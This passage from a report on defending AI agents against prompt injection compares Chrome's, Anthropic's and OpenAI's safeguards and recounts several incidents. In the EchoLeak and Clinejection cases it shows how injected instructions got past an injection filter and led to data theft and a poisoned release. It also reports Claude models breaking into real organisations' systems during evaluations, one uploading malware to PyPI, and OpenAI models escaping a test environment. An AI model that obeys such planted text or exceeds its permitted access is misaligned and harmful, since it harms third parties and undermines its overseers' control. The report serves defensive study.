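Chrome's design comes closer to the system-level defences that researchers have proposed. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages and a separate "critic" model that doesn't. Before each action, the critic receives a description of the action and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner can try again or return control to the user. Google Cloud describes the same arrangement for companies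 that use Chrome's agent.

Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content decides which sites belong on each list. Google first shipped a simpler version with only the second list. Ordinary software also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, which closes the route through which Alice's account number leaked in Dongol's example.

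Site limits work well against an attack that moves data from one site to another. They would do little for Project X in a webmail account, because the agent reads the attacker's email, opens the confidential message and sends it out, all on one permitted site. The critic, or the confirmation that Chrome tries to obtain before sending a message, would have to stop that theft. The critic can't read the attacker's page, but it sees a description of the action the planner chose, so an attacker who hijacks the planner may still influence the critic.

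Anthropic's browser agent relies more on detection. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan web content for injections and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. The company tested them with attacks from professional red-teamers, people paid to break a system, and counted only attacks that the model actually encountered:

| Model and safeguards | Attack success rate |
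|---|---:|
| Opus 4.5, none | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with the probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, none | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, with current probes and classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5, with current probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The early probes barely helped. Better training accounts for most of the improvement between the two Opus models, and the current safeguards stopped the remaining attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers designed their attacks to get past these safeguards, so an attacker who studies them might succeed more often.

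Anthropic adds fixed prohibitions, which its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists as making purchases, creating accounts, emptying the trash and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The last prohibition rules out many data-dependent tasks, such as completing a to-do list that arrives by email. The guide also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically.

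Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or open work accounts that contain sensitive company data. It recommends a separate browser profile with no access to such accounts. This repeats the trifecta advice but relies on users to follow it, and many of them presumably want a browser agent for those accounts.

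### Two coding agents with different defaults

OpenAI and Anthropic have made opposite choices about how to protect coding agents by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a fixed boundary for Codex. Commands can change files in the project folder but can't reach the network, and the agent must ask the user before it goes further. Web searches return stored results instead of live pages. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, the software deletes any configured secrets before the agent starts work, so injected instructions can't expose them.

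Codex users can turn off both the sandbox and approvals with one option, which OpenAI nicknamed `--yolo`. They can also have a second model review approval requests, but this is off by default. Internally, OpenAI does not give Codex open-ended network access, and a person or the reviewing model must approve unfamiliar sites.

Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting makes the program stop. A command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it, subject to the user's permission settings.

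On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks actions, the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. The model is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. After the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so even an imperfect check could be a large improvement for those users.

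Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, compared the two products on 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts when Codex's reviewing model was on, and in 19.03% when Codex had full access.

The comparison is better evidence for Codex's reviewer than for auto mode. The reviewer cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. On average, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser tools, which lacked the protections in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

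### EchoLeak and a poisoned software release

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files. The instructions then made Copilot write private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image, without the employee clicking anything.

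Microsoft had a filter for injections, but Aim's researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human reader and never mentioning an AI. The product also restricted where images could come from, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would pass the request on. The model read a stranger's email and the company's files in the same context, with no boundary between them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that no customers had been affected. Chrome targets the same kind of leak with a rule against loading unfamiliar addresses that a model has written.

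A case from February 2026 did reach users of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers had set up a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with stored build files. The separate process that published Cline's releases used the same files, so the tampering could expose the publishing credentials.

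Cline removed the sorting agent after Khan published his findings, but a publishing token remained valid. Eight days later, someone used the token to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. According to Khan, someone had found his test of the attack and used it to steal the credentials. Cline then replaced its long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

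Considered alone, the sorting agent came close to satisfying the Rule of Two, because it read strangers' text and could change things but held no publishing credentials. However, the shared build files connected it to a process that did hold them. A designer counting an agent's abilities therefore has to include whatever the agent can reach through other systems. Removing the agent's ability to run commands, which it didn't need for sorting bug reports, would have stopped the attack at its first step.

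### Counting injections on the web

Several organisations have searched the public web for injections. Google scanned versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most of the injections it found, malicious or not, were simple, and many seemed to be experiments or pranks by website owners.

The security company Forcepoint found identical injection templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported injections on live websites, in *Fooling AI Agents*.

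These counts measure attempts, not how many agents read the pages or obeyed the instructions. The 32% increase compares only two points in time. Common Crawl omits major social media sites, and no scan of the web can count injections in private email, where the EchoLeak attack would have appeared. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions that site owners and contributors embed, as well as those from outright adversaries, so a page that contains an injection isn't necessarily an attack on its visitors.

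The reports on EchoLeak and the Cline release prove that injections can defeat products in use, and they describe the exact steps, which helps other developers look for the same weakness. Incident reports can't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attackers tried or how many victims never noticed. A company that looks harder for incidents will also report more of them.

Prevented attacks are even harder to count. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that auto mode had refused at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. But the figure combines refusals of injected instructions, of the agent's own mistakes and of harmless actions that the classifier misjudged, and separating them would require reviewing each refusal.

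### An open network during security tests

A system-level boundary can fail without an attacker. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth incident. The models' task was to retrieve hidden text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

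In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's.

None of the four incidents involved an injected instruction. The models were doing the task their testers had set, so a defence that looked for hostile text would have found nothing. A working network block would have stopped all four regardless of the models' reasoning, and Anthropic concluded in September that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

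The company blamed the models as well as the configuration. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had disregarded evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better judgement by the model could have prevented the harm in this case, unlike in the case of the forwarded email in Project X, because a model that accepts that a stranger's computer is real can see that breaking into it is wrong.

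Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, while auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

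More is known about the scale of these incidents than of most. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which covered seven runs, and no others as serious. These counts don't give a failure rate for deployed agents, because in most of the transcripts the model had no open connection and no instruction to attack anything. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of runs with internet access, including the fourth incident.

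Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Even a correctly configured boundary can fail. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. But a routine check could have found the error in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic already instructs Claude Code users to confirm that the sandbox works by having the agent try something the sandbox should block.
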